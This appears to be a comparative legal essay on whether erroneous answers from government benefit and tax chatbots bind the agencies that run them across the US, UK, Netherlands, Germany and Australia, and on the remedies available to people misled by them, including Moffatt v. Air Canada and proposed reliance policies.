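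Claims that do not involve money, such as claims about immigration status or a permit, therefore remain possible in theory. Earlier judgments had suggested that "affirmative misconduct" by officials might be enough to bind the government, but did not define the term. By 1990 the Court had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. An ordinary chatbot error looks like carelessness, which has not been enough. An agency that knew its chatbot was misinforming visa holders and left it running for months would be in a weaker position.

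People also have a better chance when they are resisting a punishment. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Court let a company accused of polluting a river argue that official regulations had misled it. Justice White, who joined the majority in *Richmond*, distinguished the two cases on the ground that the government may lawfully choose to drop a prosecution, whereas paying Richmond would have broken a statute. By that reasoning, a business that followed a chatbot's answer has a stronger argument against a fine than a claimant has for a benefit.

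*Richmond* lets an agency reach the correct result despite bad advice, but it does not absolve the agency of the consequences of its own errors, including a failure to give a notice the law requires. In a 2005 Federal Circuit case about federal employment, one opinion criticised an appeals board for treating the ruling as an excuse for such a failure.

State courts can be more generous with state programmes. In *Lentz v. McMahon* (1989), the California Supreme Court allowed welfare claimants to rely on estoppel where an official's mistake had made them miss a procedural step and they would otherwise suffer great hardship. Hansen might have won under that rule, but the woman with the extra shifts would not, because an earnings limit is a condition of the benefit itself.

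### Legitimate expectation in the United Kingdom

British courts deal with official statements mainly through the doctrine of legitimate expectation, under which they may protect an expectation created by a public body's promise or practice. Monckton Chambers (2011), a set of barristers, notes that judges in tax cases repeatedly start from *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agencies* (1990). In that case, investors who had bought bonds linked to a price index argued that the tax authority had indicated it would treat the increase in value as a capital gain, and so could not tax it as income.

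They lost. Lord Justice Bingham held that a taxpayer who wants to hold the authority to an answer must first disclose everything relevant, make clear that he wants a considered ruling, and say how he intends to use it. The answer must then be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", as quoted in the case summary *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn*.

This test suits companies with accountants better than benefits claimants, who often cannot disclose everything relevant because they are asking in order to find out what is relevant. This is less of a problem when the chatbot asks the questions. If it asked a claimant only about her earnings and she answered truthfully, the public body could hardly complain later that she had not mentioned her savings.

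Even a clear answer to a full question normally does not bind a public body if it conflicts with a statute. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing the home it had promised a severely disabled woman for life, because breaking the promise would have been an abuse of power, but the authority was legally free to keep the home open. According to the case summary, the tax authority likewise has to honour a statement only if doing so would not prevent it from carrying out its statutory duties.

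### The Dutch and German rules on promises

Dutch courts reach the balancing of interests more readily. On 29 May 2019, in a dispute about an Amsterdam roof terrace, the country's highest general administrative court set out a test that the civil courts have since adopted. VNG's *Het vertrouwensbeginsel in het privaatrecht* (2022), a guide from the association of Dutch municipalities, explains its three questions:

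1. Did the authority's words or conduct reasonably give the person the impression of a deliberate position on how it would use its power in her case?
2. Could she reasonably assume that the speaker was expressing the view of the body with that power?
3. Do weightier interests stand in the way of keeping the promise?

In one of the guide's examples, an official told a leaseholder that ground rents usually rose to three or four times the old amount. The statement was not a promise, because the leaseholder already knew that a valuation would determine the new rent. In another example, an alderman could not create an expectation that the municipal council would change a zoning plan, because only the council could change it.

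At the third step, the court gives heavy weight to the interest of the person who relied on the promise, but it may weigh that interest against a conflict with the law, the general interest or harm to other people. VBK's *Schadevergoeding op grond van het vertrouwensbeginsel in het bestuursrecht* describes a case from October 2024 in which a municipality had promised an owner that he could divide a house into separate homes, then ordered him to undo the work. The court accepted that the municipality had made a promise but let it enforce its zoning plan. An authority in that position may owe compensation.

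Peter Wattel, the advocate-general who advised the court in the Amsterdam case, wanted this shift. His *Overzicht van en commentaar op de toepassing van het vertrouwensbeginsel* (2019) reviewed how the court had applied its older test to planning disputes. According to Niederer's *Het vertrouwensbeginsel nieuwe stijl*, Wattel recommended relaxing the first two steps so that more cases would reach the third. He made an exception for promises that overstep the separation of powers, and a benefits agency's promise to ignore an earnings limit set by parliament comes close to being such a promise.

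Germany has a more formal rule. Under section 38 of its Administrative Procedure Act, a competent authority's assurance that it will or will not issue a particular administrative act, such as a building permit, takes effect only if it is in writing. The separate code for social benefits has nearly the same rule. An electronic document can replace paper, but it needs a safeguard such as a qualified electronic signature, which identifies the signatory and reveals later changes.

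An assurance that meets these requirements generally binds the authority until the authority withdraws it, even if its content is unlawful, and the rules on withdrawal protect people who relied on it in good faith. It also stops binding if the facts or the law change so much that the authority would not, or could not lawfully, have given it. The weakness of the German rule is that the people who most need a signed assurance are unlikely to know to ask for one. A chatbot could tell them and offer a form for requesting it.

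### Whether a chatbot can make a promise

Courts developed all these rules for clerks, letters and leaflets. No ruling from 2024 to 2026 on whether a chatbot's answers bind the public body that runs it appears to have become a leading authority, though a lower court or tribunal may have decided such a case with little publicity. The best-known chatbot judgment, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved an airline.

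A promise commits the public body to a course of action ("We will not reduce your benefit if you take these shifts"), whereas information describes the law ("The earnings limit is 1,000"). The chatbot's answer to the woman falls between the two, because it stated a general limit but also told her she could keep her benefit. The more facts a chatbot asks for before it answers, the more the answer resembles a position on her case. The resemblance would be stronger still if she had logged in and the chatbot had looked up her benefit record.

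An agency might argue that its chatbot cannot make a promise because a language model cannot intend anything. The Australian court in *Pintarich* accepted a similar argument when it held that a computer-generated letter that no official had read contained no decision. The argument is much harder to make under the Dutch test, which depends on the impression the words reasonably gave the person and does not require proof that an official deliberated. The Dutch approach seems better, because a claimant can judge an answer only by its words and cannot know how much thought went into it. German law avoids the problem by requiring a signed document, so an official or an authorised process has to adopt the text first.

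### Whether the words count as the public body's

If an agency puts a chatbot on its own website under its own name, attributing the chatbot's answers to the agency should be the easiest part of the claim. A person can reasonably assume that the chatbot gives the agency's view, and it should not matter that a contractor built it. British courts have also considered what the person could know about the speaker. In *Timothy Rex Bamber, R (on the application of) v Commissioners of HMRC*, the officer who negotiated a tax agreement with a travel company had never made one before. The judge found nothing to suggest that she was unsuitable, or that the company and its accountants could have known if she had been.

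It is harder to bind a public body to an answer from a government-wide chatbot that another body runs. America.gov answers questions about benefits that other agencies administer, and the team behind GOV.UK Chat doesn't decide claims. The appeals board that first heard Richmond's case rejected his argument partly because the bad advice came from the Navy rather than the office that ran the annuity. A Dutch court might also hesitate to let one body bind another. But a government that tells people to bring all their questions to one place invites them to treat the answers as coming from the whole government, so it would be unfair for it to disown an answer later because the wrong body gave it.

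Attribution is simpler when staff use the chatbot and answer the public themselves. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, has been developing BelBot, a generative chatbot that only its telephone staff would use to help them answer callers. If a staff member repeats an error from BelBot, an official has given the wrong answer, so the ordinary rules for officials apply.

### What standard caveats do to the claim

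In the United States, a caveat adds little to the agency's defence against a claim for money, because the agency would win without it. In Britain, the question is whether "AI can make mistakes" is a relevant qualification under *MFK*. The agency would argue that it is, because the agency told users to check. The claimant could reply that the same sentence appears under every answer, right or wrong, so it gives her no information about the earnings limit. She could add that she had already checked by asking the agency.

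A warning that states who can give a binding answer damages her case more. In the House of Lords' *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners Ex p Matrix Securities Ltd* (1994), a local tax inspector had approved an investment scheme. Head office had earlier written that local assurances would not bind it, and it revoked the approval. The company lost, although Lord Griffiths accepted that the inspector had made a bad mistake. A notice that a chatbot's answers never bind the agency, with a link to the office whose answers do, would have a similar effect if people saw it and the office replied in time to be useful.

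In the Netherlands, VNG lists a caveat as one factor in deciding whether there was a promise, alongside the expertise of those involved. A layperson who reads a specific figure above a vague caveat should therefore have a stronger claim than a property developer would. But none of this has been tested on a chatbot, and a general caveat could well defeat borderline claims.

### The claimant's case in four countries

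If she receives a federal benefit in the United States, her claim fails under *Richmond* because she wants to keep money for months in which the statute denied it to her. The court need not ask whether the chatbot made a promise or whether her reliance was reasonable. Mr. Richmond sought payments that the government had withheld, whereas this agency is reclaiming money it has already paid, but both cases involve the same kind of statutory limit. Her best hope is a statute that lets the agency waive the debt.

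In the United Kingdom, she can show a clear statement if she persuades the court to disregard the caveat. She gave the chatbot the facts it asked for but never requested a considered ruling, which might already defeat her claim under a strict reading of *MFK*. Even if it doesn't, her claim fails because the benefits office cannot lawfully raise the limit. The office does, however, have discretion over whether to recover the overpayment. In *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), officials had wrongly assured a Universal Credit claimant that she was entitled to her payments, and the High Court held that the department acted unlawfully when it refused to waive the debt. She should therefore challenge the demand for 4,200 rather than the limit.

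The Dutch court would first ask whether the answer gave her the impression that the agency had taken a deliberate position on her case. That is doubtful because the answer stated a general limit, though it helps her that she asked about specific shifts. If the agency ran the chatbot itself, the answer should be attributable to it. At the third step, the conflict with the statute weighs heavily against letting her keep earning 980 with full benefit.

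But Dutch benefits law gives her another argument. In April 2024 the Centrale Raad van Beroep (2024), the highest court for social security, ruled in the case of a man whose disability benefit was being reclaimed by the benefits agency because of his studies and earnings. It held that the agency had to weigh the interests involved and could not reach a disproportionate result. The chatbot's answer would be part of that assessment. Lower courts have also softened the effect of correcting official errors. When the agency found that it had set the end date of a woman's benefit too late and shortened the payment period, the Rechtbank Zeeland-West-Brabant (2019) gave her a six-month transitional period.

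In Germany, she has no assurance under the rule on promises because she has no signed document. She may still be able to contest the repayment. The rules on reclaiming benefits leave the agency some discretion in unusual cases, and its own wrong answer could make her case unusual.

| Question | United States (federal) | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot's answer the right kind of statement? | Irrelevant to a claim for money | Perhaps, if the caveat does not count | Doubtful | No, it lacks written form |
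| Does it count as the agency's? | Irrelevant to a claim for money | Probably | Probably | Only the competent authority can give an assurance |
| Can she keep full benefit while earning 980? | No | No | Very unlikely | No |
| What might reduce the 4,200? | A statutory waiver | Discretion over recovery | The duty to weigh interests | Discretion in unusual cases |

She cannot get the higher limit in any of the four countries. The differences are mostly about the debt.

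### Arguments over a stronger rule

Blank and Osofsky want more protection for people who rely on automated guidance, but they do not propose that wrong answers should change the law. According to Procedurally Taxing, they would let taxpayers avoid certain penalties if they reasonably relied on a tool such as the Interactive Tax Assistant. Taxpayers can use advice from a paid expert to escape a penalty, but they generally cannot use answers from the government's free tool this way. The tool carries a notice that its answers are not the kind of written advice that protects against penalties.

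One objection is that people would manipulate the tool. A taxpayer who had already claimed a deduction could enter invented facts until he got the answer he wanted, then print it. Blank and Osofsky reply that he would still have to show that his reliance was reasonable and in good faith. A dated record of every question and answer would help the tax authority expose him and help an honest taxpayer prove her case.

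Research on Dutch tax information supports a broader change. *Voorlichting door de Belastingdienst in rechtsstatelijke context* (Cramwinckel, 2022) examines from both the legal and the citizen's perspective how far people may rely on what the tax authority tells them. The chapter *Confrontatie van het juridisch perspectief met het burgerperspectief* starts from the conclusion that the current rules no longer fit the reality they govern. For example, courts attach great weight to the distinction between a promise and mere information, which hardly matters to the person asking.

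The arguments against liability in *Richmond* do not all apply equally well to chatbots. The majority thought it unrealistic to expect perfect performance from hundreds of thousands of employees, and feared endless litigation over real and imagined misinformation. But an agency has only one chatbot to correct, and with proper records it can check in minutes what the chatbot told someone. Collusion between a claimant and a friendly clerk, another old worry about estoppel, is also much less likely with a chatbot.

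The constitutional worry becomes more serious with a chatbot, because a government that disliked a benefit restriction could misdescribe it to the public by changing one instruction, when it would once have had to persuade thousands of staff to do so. Protecting claimants could also be expensive. If the chatbot gave the wrong earnings limit to 10,000 people in the woman's position, letting them all keep the benefit would cost 42 million. Without protection, however, these people, who are on disability benefits, would have to find the money themselves.

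Agencies might also give less advice if their chatbots' answers bound them. A legal department worried about liability could make a chatbot refuse any question that mentions the user's own circumstances, and those are the questions people most need to ask. This is an argument against binding agencies to every answer. It is a much weaker argument against relief from penalties, or against a duty to consider the chatbot's error before reclaiming money, because the agency would then lose only what it gained from its own mistake.

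## Repairing losses caused by wrong answers

Even when a wrong answer does not bind a public body, other remedies may make up some of the loss. They work best for a person who met every condition of a benefit but did not apply because of what the public body told her. Paying her for the missed months gives her only what the legislature meant her to have. The woman who took extra shifts broke a condition of the benefit, so the most she can hope for is to avoid a penalty or part of the debt.

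### Backdating an application in the United States

In 1989, eight years after Hansen lost her case over a Social Security official's wrong answer, Congress changed the law. Under 42 U.S.C. 402(j)(5), if misinformation from Social Security staff stops someone from applying for a monthly benefit, the agency treats her as having applied on the day she received the misinformation or the day she became eligible, whichever is later. A parallel provision covers Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which supports elderly and disabled people on low incomes. Neither provision covers misinformation given before 1983, so neither would have helped Hansen.

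The Social Security Administration's regulation implementing the law, *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, includes the example of a widow who asks about widow's benefits at 60. An employee tells her she must be 62. When she returns at 62 and learns that this was wrong, she can apply and ask for a filing date two years earlier.

She must have asked specifically about her own eligibility, or that of someone she could apply for. Misleading and incomplete answers count as well as false ones. The Social Security Administration's staff manual, *Misinformation* (2023), gives the example of a person who had earned over $95,000 so far that year but had not worked for two months. An employee said that the earnings were too high and did not mention the "grace year", a rule that can allow payment for months without work. This broad definition would help chatbot users, who often get answers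 that are correct but leave out an exception.

The claimant has to prove that the misinformation stopped her from applying. The best evidence is a letter from the agency or its own record of the contact. Her word alone is not enough, but a neighbour who went with her to the office can support it. Under the manual, staff should decide in her favour unless there is reasonable doubt or clear evidence against her. An official other than the one who gave the answer makes the decision, and she can appeal it. She can raise the matter at any time, but she must also file an ordinary application. The Social Security Administration expected about 1,000 people a year to use the procedure (*Deemed Application Date Based on Misinformation*, 1994).

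### Whether a chatbot is an "officer or employee"

The statute covers misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the agency. The regulation adds that the employee must have been acting in "his or her official capacity", which is hard to apply to software. This is a practical problem, since in 2022 ACUS listed the Social Security Administration among the agencies that had recently introduced or tried automated guidance.

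The Social Security Administration has extended the word "employee" beyond its own staff before. Its manual includes State Department staff who handle claims abroad, because they "stand in the place of" its own employees. Another of its regulations adds some Veterans Affairs staff in the Philippines for a small benefit paid to certain veterans. A claimant could argue that a chatbot also stands in an employee's place when it answers a question that a clerk would otherwise have answered, though the agency has so far added only people.

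She could argue instead that the employees who set up the chatbot gave her the misinformation through it, much as an official gives information through a form letter. But the regulation judges an answer by the facts that the employee knew or should have known. In another of its examples, an employee overlooks a special rule for people under 31 and tells a 22-year-old disabled woman that she has not worked long enough. An employee can see a caller's age in her record, but if she did not give her age to an anonymous chatbot, it is unclear what anyone "should have been aware" of.

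The agency also excludes general pamphlets and website information. According to the manual, such material explains the basic programme and does not cover exceptions or complicated cases. A chatbot's reply to a woman who has described her work history is not general, so this exclusion should not defeat her claim. The agency does run a risk, though, if its chatbot draws on those pages.

Under the current wording, a chatbot's answer probably does not qualify. Congress wanted to protect people from the agency's mistakes, and staff were the obvious source of those in 1989, but courts tend to read laws authorizing public payments strictly. The agency could try to extend the rule on its own. In 1994 it used its general power to set filing requirements to apply the SSI version to some state payments that the statute did not mention.

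The regulation also excludes information from other government agencies. The General Services Administration runs America.gov, so the regulation would not cover a person whom the site misled about Social Security, even if the law treated chatbots as employees.

For now, it is worth telephoning the agency after an unfavourable answer from a chatbot. If an employee repeats the mistake, the rule applies because the misinformation has then come from an employee.

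### Relief from tax penalties

Section 6404(f) of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code has the same limit. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must cancel a penalty that results from erroneous written advice by "an officer or employee" of the agency, acting in an official capacity. The taxpayer must have made a specific written request, supplied adequate and accurate information, and reasonably relied on the reply. The IRS's final regulations (1990) use the same wording about who must give the advice.

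A conversation with a chatbot meets more of these conditions than a telephone call does. The taxpayer types a question and receives a written reply, and the record shows which facts she gave. But the reply must still come from an officer or employee, and a court would need to read those words very loosely to include software.

Cauble, in *Disclaimers*, calls the Interactive Tax Assistant's notice about section 6404(f) cryptic and points out that it omits other harms. Despite the notice, taxpayers can sometimes defend against a penalty by showing that they acted with reasonable cause and in good faith.

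Section 6404(f) would not make up the whole loss even if it covered chatbots. Suppose a wrong answer leads a taxpayer to underpay by $2,000, and the IRS adds the usual 20% penalty for inaccuracy. The section would cancel the $400 penalty, but she would still owe the $2,000 and the interest on it. It would not help someone who overpaid because a chatbot told her she could not claim a deduction.

### Remedies in Britain, Germany and Australia

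British benefits law allows the Department for Work and Pensions to correct a decision at any time if it resulted from "official error". This means an error by an officer of the department or of HMRC that nobody outside those bodies materially contributed to. So if an official miscalculates a pensioner's income, the department can pay arrears going back many years. But the rule applies only if the department has made a decision, so it does not help a person who never applied.

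The rule may also be no help to a person who applied but entered a wrong figure because of GOV.UK Chat. The department could argue that both she and the separate department that runs the chatbot contributed to the error. For jobseeker's allowance, officials can accept a claim up to three months late if information from "an officer" led the claimant to think it would fail. The word "officer" raises the American problem again.

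British complaints procedures are more flexible. The Department for Work and Pensions can make special payments to people who lose money because of its maladministration. If it refuses, a claimant can ask her member of parliament to refer the case to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, normally within a year of learning of the problem. The ombudsman can investigate anything done "by or on behalf of" a government department, which should include its chatbot's answers. A single wrong answer may not be maladministration, but failing to test the chatbot or to correct a known mistake could be.

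The weakness of this route is that the government can refuse to pay. In March 2024 the ombudsman suggested paying £1,000 to £2,950 to each woman whom the department had told too late about a rise in her pension age. The government rejected the suggestion in December 2024.

German courts offer a much stronger remedy, the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*, which they developed without a specific statute. It puts a person in the position she would be in if she had been advised correctly. She must show that the benefits authority breached a duty to her, usually the duty to advise people about their rights under section 14 of the first book of the Social Code, and that the breach caused her loss. She must also show that the authority can repair the loss by a lawful act, such as treating a late application as if it had arrived on time. She need not prove that anyone was careless. Arrears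 generally go back no more than four years.

The duty to advise falls on the authority, so it should not matter whether a clerk or a chatbot gave the answer. If the chatbot asked her about her circumstances, the authority would find it hard to argue that the chatbot provides only general information for the public, which normally gives nobody a personal claim. The remedy cannot change facts. An authority can lawfully accept a late form, but it cannot treat a woman who earned 980 as if she had earned 780.

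Australia's Scheme for Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration lets most federal agencies compensate people harmed by their mistakes, even when the agencies are not legally liable. The scheme's definition of defective administration includes giving advice that was incorrect or ambiguous in the circumstances, which describes a chatbot's typical errors well. Payments have no upper limit, but nobody has a right to one, and the agency that made the mistake decides the claim. A disappointed claimant can complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can only recommend that the agency reconsider.

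### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In private law, a person may be able to sue a company for a loss that its chatbot caused. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and read in its answer that a passenger could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt then bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow requests after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

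The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. The argument would have been weak even if a human agent had given the information, since companies are generally liable for what their agents tell customers in the course of their work.

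Air Canada also pointed to the correct page. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. A defence based on the airline's contract terms failed because it had not supplied the relevant terms. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced ones. With interest and tribunal fees, the total was C$812.02. (The two tickets cost C$1,640.36, but the decision uses C$1,630.36, so the damages appear to be C$10 too low.)

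*Moffatt v. Air Canada* has had more attention than its legal weight justifies. In an email to other private-law scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described the case as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The airline supplied no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal could not examine whether better testing would have prevented the error.

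Governments are also harder to sue. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal based Air Canada's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, which a benefits agency does not have with a claimant. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims against the federal government that arise from misrepresentation. English courts occasionally allow such claims against public bodies. In *Welton v North Cornwall District Council* (1996), a council was liable after its environmental health officer made guest-house owners do expensive work that the law did not require. But the tribunal's reasoning about responsibility in *Moffatt* applies just as well to a public body, which chooses, configures and publishes its chatbot.

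### Six months of lost benefit

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot in March whether she qualifies for a benefit of $1,000 a month. She gives it all the relevant facts, but it wrongly tells her she does not qualify. In September a friend tells her about the mistake and she applies. The benefit starts in the month of application, so she has lost $6,000 in payments for March to August. The table uses the same amount for every country. For the United Kingdom, it also applies the three months of ordinary backdating that Pension Credit allows.

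| Route | If an employee misled her | If a chatbot misled her | What she must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deemed filing date | $6,000 | Probably nothing | That she asked about her eligibility and the answer stopped her from applying, with evidence beyond her own word |
| US penalty relief, section 6404(f) | Nothing | Nothing | Not relevant, as it covers only tax penalties |
| UK ordinary backdating | $3,000 | $3,000 | That she qualified during the three months |
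| UK correction of official error | Nothing | Nothing | An error in a decision, which she does not have |
| UK special payment or ombudsman | Up to the other $3,000 | Up to the other $3,000 | Maladministration that caused the loss |
| Germany | $6,000 | Probably $6,000 | A breach of the duty to advise, and that she would otherwise have applied in March |
| Australia | Up to $6,000, at the agency's discretion | Up to $6,000, at the agency's discretion | Incorrect or ambiguous advice that caused the loss |
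| Negligence claim, as in *Moffatt* | Up to $6,000, if no immunity applies | Up to $6,000, if no immunity applies | A duty of care, carelessness, reasonable reliance and loss |

If she had not reached the qualifying age until May, she would recover $4,000 instead of $6,000 under the American route, because the filing date cannot be earlier than the date she became eligible.

The hardest part of most of these claims is proving what happened. If a chatbot wrongly told a claimant in March that she did not qualify, a copy of the conversation would show the question and the answer, but not that she would have applied if the answer had been right. It would help her a great deal if she had asked where to find the form just before the chatbot gave that answer. If she saved nothing and the agency deleted its records after 28 days, she may have no evidence by September except her own account.

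### AskCA's disclaimers

The California Office of Data and Innovation updated its conditions of use for AskCA on 30 September 2026. By using the chatbot, people accept that the office "values, but does not guarantee" its accuracy. The office does not promise that the content is complete or adequate, and disclaims liability for errors and omissions. It also refuses any warranty of merchantability or of freedom from computer viruses, which suggests that a lawyer adapted the text from a commercial template.

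The office's stated reason is that AI may supply information that is wrong, out of date or unsuitable for the user's situation. This is true, and users need to know it. AskCA is also a prototype, and the office has no power to grant the benefits described, because it does not run them.

The objection is that the state invites people to trust the chatbot, then leaves them to bear the loss when its answers are wrong. The California Office of Data and Innovation promises "trusted, helpful resources" and says users will spend less time searching. The Governor of California's *Government, made easier* (2026) promised answers "backed by verified sources" and "clear and actionable guidance". But a user who follows the conditions has to find the right agency and ask it the same question, which is the work AskCA is supposed to save her.

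The disclaimers probably add little to the state's legal protection. Under the California Government Code's *Liability of Public Entities* (2005), a public body is liable for an injury only where a statute makes it so. One section creates liability for the acts of employees, but the Code's *§ 818.8* (1963) excludes misrepresentation by an employee, whether negligent or intentional.

Here the claimant would want to argue that a chatbot is not an employee, to avoid the immunity. But if she succeeds, she can no longer rely on the section that makes the state liable for its employees. If she instead blames the staff who built AskCA, the immunity applies again. The immunity has limits, and the claimant in *Burden v. County of Santa Clara* (2000) argued that it covers only commercial or financial dealings, but losing a benefit is a financial loss.

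Since the law already protects the state, the office could shorten its disclaimers and write them to help users. For example, it could replace the warning that AI makes mistakes with "Do not decide against applying because of this answer", and put that beside any answer about eligibility.

Research on tax guidance suggests that people pay little attention to general disclaimers. *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) asked 2,191 American adults to read about a taxpayer who had consulted an IRS publication, the helpline or the Interactive Tax Assistant. Depending on the group, 29% to 95% interpreted the guidance in a way that was or might be wrong. Most of them were very or extremely confident in their interpretation.

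In two scenarios, the guidance was too favourable to the taxpayer. Among respondents who saw the Interactive Tax Assistant's answer, which included a disclaimer, 36% in one scenario and 49% in the other thought the taxpayer would avoid penalties. Among those who saw the publications, 43% and 48% thought so. Each group had fewer than 200 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. One respondent asked, "If they're not responsible for the advice they provide what's the point?" but few mentioned the disclaimer.

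Cauble argues that guidance can be useful without being binding if it helps people reach the right conclusion more often. This is a good reason to offer a chatbot, but not to make the person it misleads bear the whole loss. Cauble also accepts that the argument may fail for questions that depend heavily on individual facts.

ACUS deals with reliance in paragraphs 18 to 20 of its recommendation. In paragraphs 18 and 20, it gives advice on the dated record and on warning users that the agency may depart from an answer. In paragraph 19, it asks agencies to consider whether good-faith reliance on an automated answer should be a defence against a penalty or other consequence of breaking a rule, and to announce their position prominently.

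These three paragraphs would make agencies more honest, but an agency could follow them all and still refuse to help anyone. Paragraph 19 also focuses on people who broke a rule because of a wrong answer and does not clearly cover people who missed a benefit, although those who missed a benefit have the stronger case for repayment.

### Terms of a workable reliance policy

A public body can promise to repair some losses without promising that every answer is right. A workable policy would have these terms:

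1. **Whose answers count.** The body treats an answer from its own chatbot, or from a government-wide one that covers its benefits, as if an employee had given it.
2. **Missed applications.** If a wrong or incomplete answer stopped an eligible person from applying, the body backdates her application to the day of the answer, or to the day she became eligible if that was later. She must apply within a fixed time of learning about the mistake, such as three months.
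3. **Penalties.** The body cancels a penalty if she followed the answer in good faith and truthfully gave the facts the chatbot asked for. She still owes the tax itself.
4. **Overpayments.** Before reclaiming money, the body considers its own error and her ability to repay, and it can write off all or part of the debt.
5. **Proof.** A saved conversation or the body's own record is enough to show what the chatbot told her. If the body has deleted its record, it accepts a credible account that fits the other evidence.
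6. **Limits.** The policy does not protect someone who invented facts, knew that the answer was wrong, or kept relying on it after receiving a correction.
7. **Who decides.** An official outside the chatbot team decides the claim, gives written reasons and explains how to challenge the result.

The second term is the most valuable, and the most likely to need legislation, because statutes often fix the date from which a benefit is payable. For Social Security, Congress could extend the existing rule to misinformation from "any automated system" that answers on the agency's behalf. Cancelling penalties and writing off debts often fall within powers that agencies already have. Where they do, the body can adopt those terms at once and display a short notice with each answer:

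> This answer may be wrong, and it does not change the law. You can still apply even if the answer is that you do not qualify. We recommend saving a copy. If you lose money because you followed this answer, you can ask us to backdate your application, cancel a penalty or reduce a debt.

The notice should include only remedies the public body can provide. If the body has no power to backdate applications, the notice should tell people to apply now, even if they are unsure whether they qualify.

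## Keeping applications, appeals and human help open

Someone who gives up after a chatbot tells her "you do not qualify" has nothing to appeal against. Backdating may repair the loss, but only if she discovers the mistake and can prove what happened. She is much better off if her application arrives on the day she asks. Several benefits have rules that help people who telephone or visit an office apply that day, and a chatbot can defeat those rules without anyone intending it.

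### Enquiries that fix the date of a claim

SSI, the US benefit for elderly and disabled people on low incomes, has one of the most generous rules for protecting an applicant's filing date. If a woman telephones or visits Social Security to ask whether she is eligible, the agency uses that day as her filing date, as long as she applies within 60 days of a notice it then sends her. SSI starts in the month after the filing date, so if she calls on 28 June and completes her application on 10 August, her payments begin in July. If she had asked a chatbot on a website instead, they would probably begin in September, because the regulation mentions only enquiries in person or by telephone. At the full federal rate for 2026, $994 a month, she would lose $1,988 for July and August.

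Social Security's retirement and disability insurance have a stricter rule. The claimant must sign a written statement that she intends to claim benefits, then apply within six months of the agency's notice. An anonymous message to a chatbot is in writing, but it isn't signed.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs lets veterans register an "intent to file", which protects the date of a claim for a year. They can do this by starting an online application, sending a form or telling designated staff, who write it down. *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year* (Will, 2026) reports that the department's new chatbot collects no identifying information, so it cannot register an intent to file. But a veteran who tells the chatbot that she wants to claim for hearing loss might reasonably think she has started her claim.

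In Britain, the date of a claim for Attendance Allowance, a benefit for disabled pensioners, can depend on how the claimant gets the form. If she phones for it and returns it within six weeks, her claim counts from the day of the call, but if she downloads it, the claim counts from the day the department receives it. A chatbot that links to the download could therefore cost someone who takes four weeks to return the form about £300, even at the lower rate.

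The US rules for food assistance go further and regulate what staff say. When a household contacts the office and shows interest in getting help, or mentions something that suggests it is short of food, the state agency must encourage it to apply the same day. The first payment depends on the date of application:

```
first payment = full monthly amount × (31 − day of the month) / 30
```

A household due $300 a month gets the full amount if it applies on the 1st, but only $100 if it applies on the 21st. A chatbot could easily cause that delay by advising the household to collect its payslips before applying.

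These rules take little extra work to follow. When someone's question suggests that she may want a benefit, the chatbot should offer to record her name, contact details and the date, and send them to the office that handles claims. It should do this before it predicts whether she qualifies. If the law requires a telephone call or a particular form, the chatbot should give her the number or the form and explain that a delay may cost her money.

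The chatbot's prediction also needs careful wording. To leave the claim open, it can say "You may be over the income limit, but only the benefits office can decide, and you can apply today" instead of "you do not qualify."

One objection to this advice is that it will produce many hopeless applications. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people that they do not qualify, but 50 of them do qualify for £60 a week and so lose £3,000 a week between them. If all 1,000 applied and each of the 950 hopeless claims cost £50 to process, the office would spend £47,500 on those claims, about what the 50 people lose in 16 weeks. The hopeless applicants would also waste an afternoon each. So the chatbot need not encourage a 30-year-old to claim a pension, but it should encourage people to apply if their answer depends on a figure near a limit or on a fact it has not asked about.

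### *Goldberg* and *Mathews*

The constitutional cases concern a later step, when the government already pays someone and wants to stop. Before *Goldberg v. Kelly*, New York City let welfare recipients object in writing to a senior official, but they could not appear in person until after the payments had ended. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the written objection was not enough and the chance to appear in person came too late. An eligible person who loses her welfare may have nothing to live on while she argues her case.

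The city therefore had to give her timely notice with reasons and let her speak to an impartial decision-maker before the cut-off. It also had to let her question witnesses against her and bring a lawyer if she could find one. Letters were inadequate because many recipients could not write well, and because they could not use a letter to respond to the concerns of the official reading it. The Court wanted hearings "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard".

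Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court set out a general test with three factors:

- **The private interest:** what the person stands to lose, and for how long.
- **The risk of error:** how likely the present procedure is to produce a wrong result, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk.
- **The government's burden:** the money and staff time that the safeguard would take.

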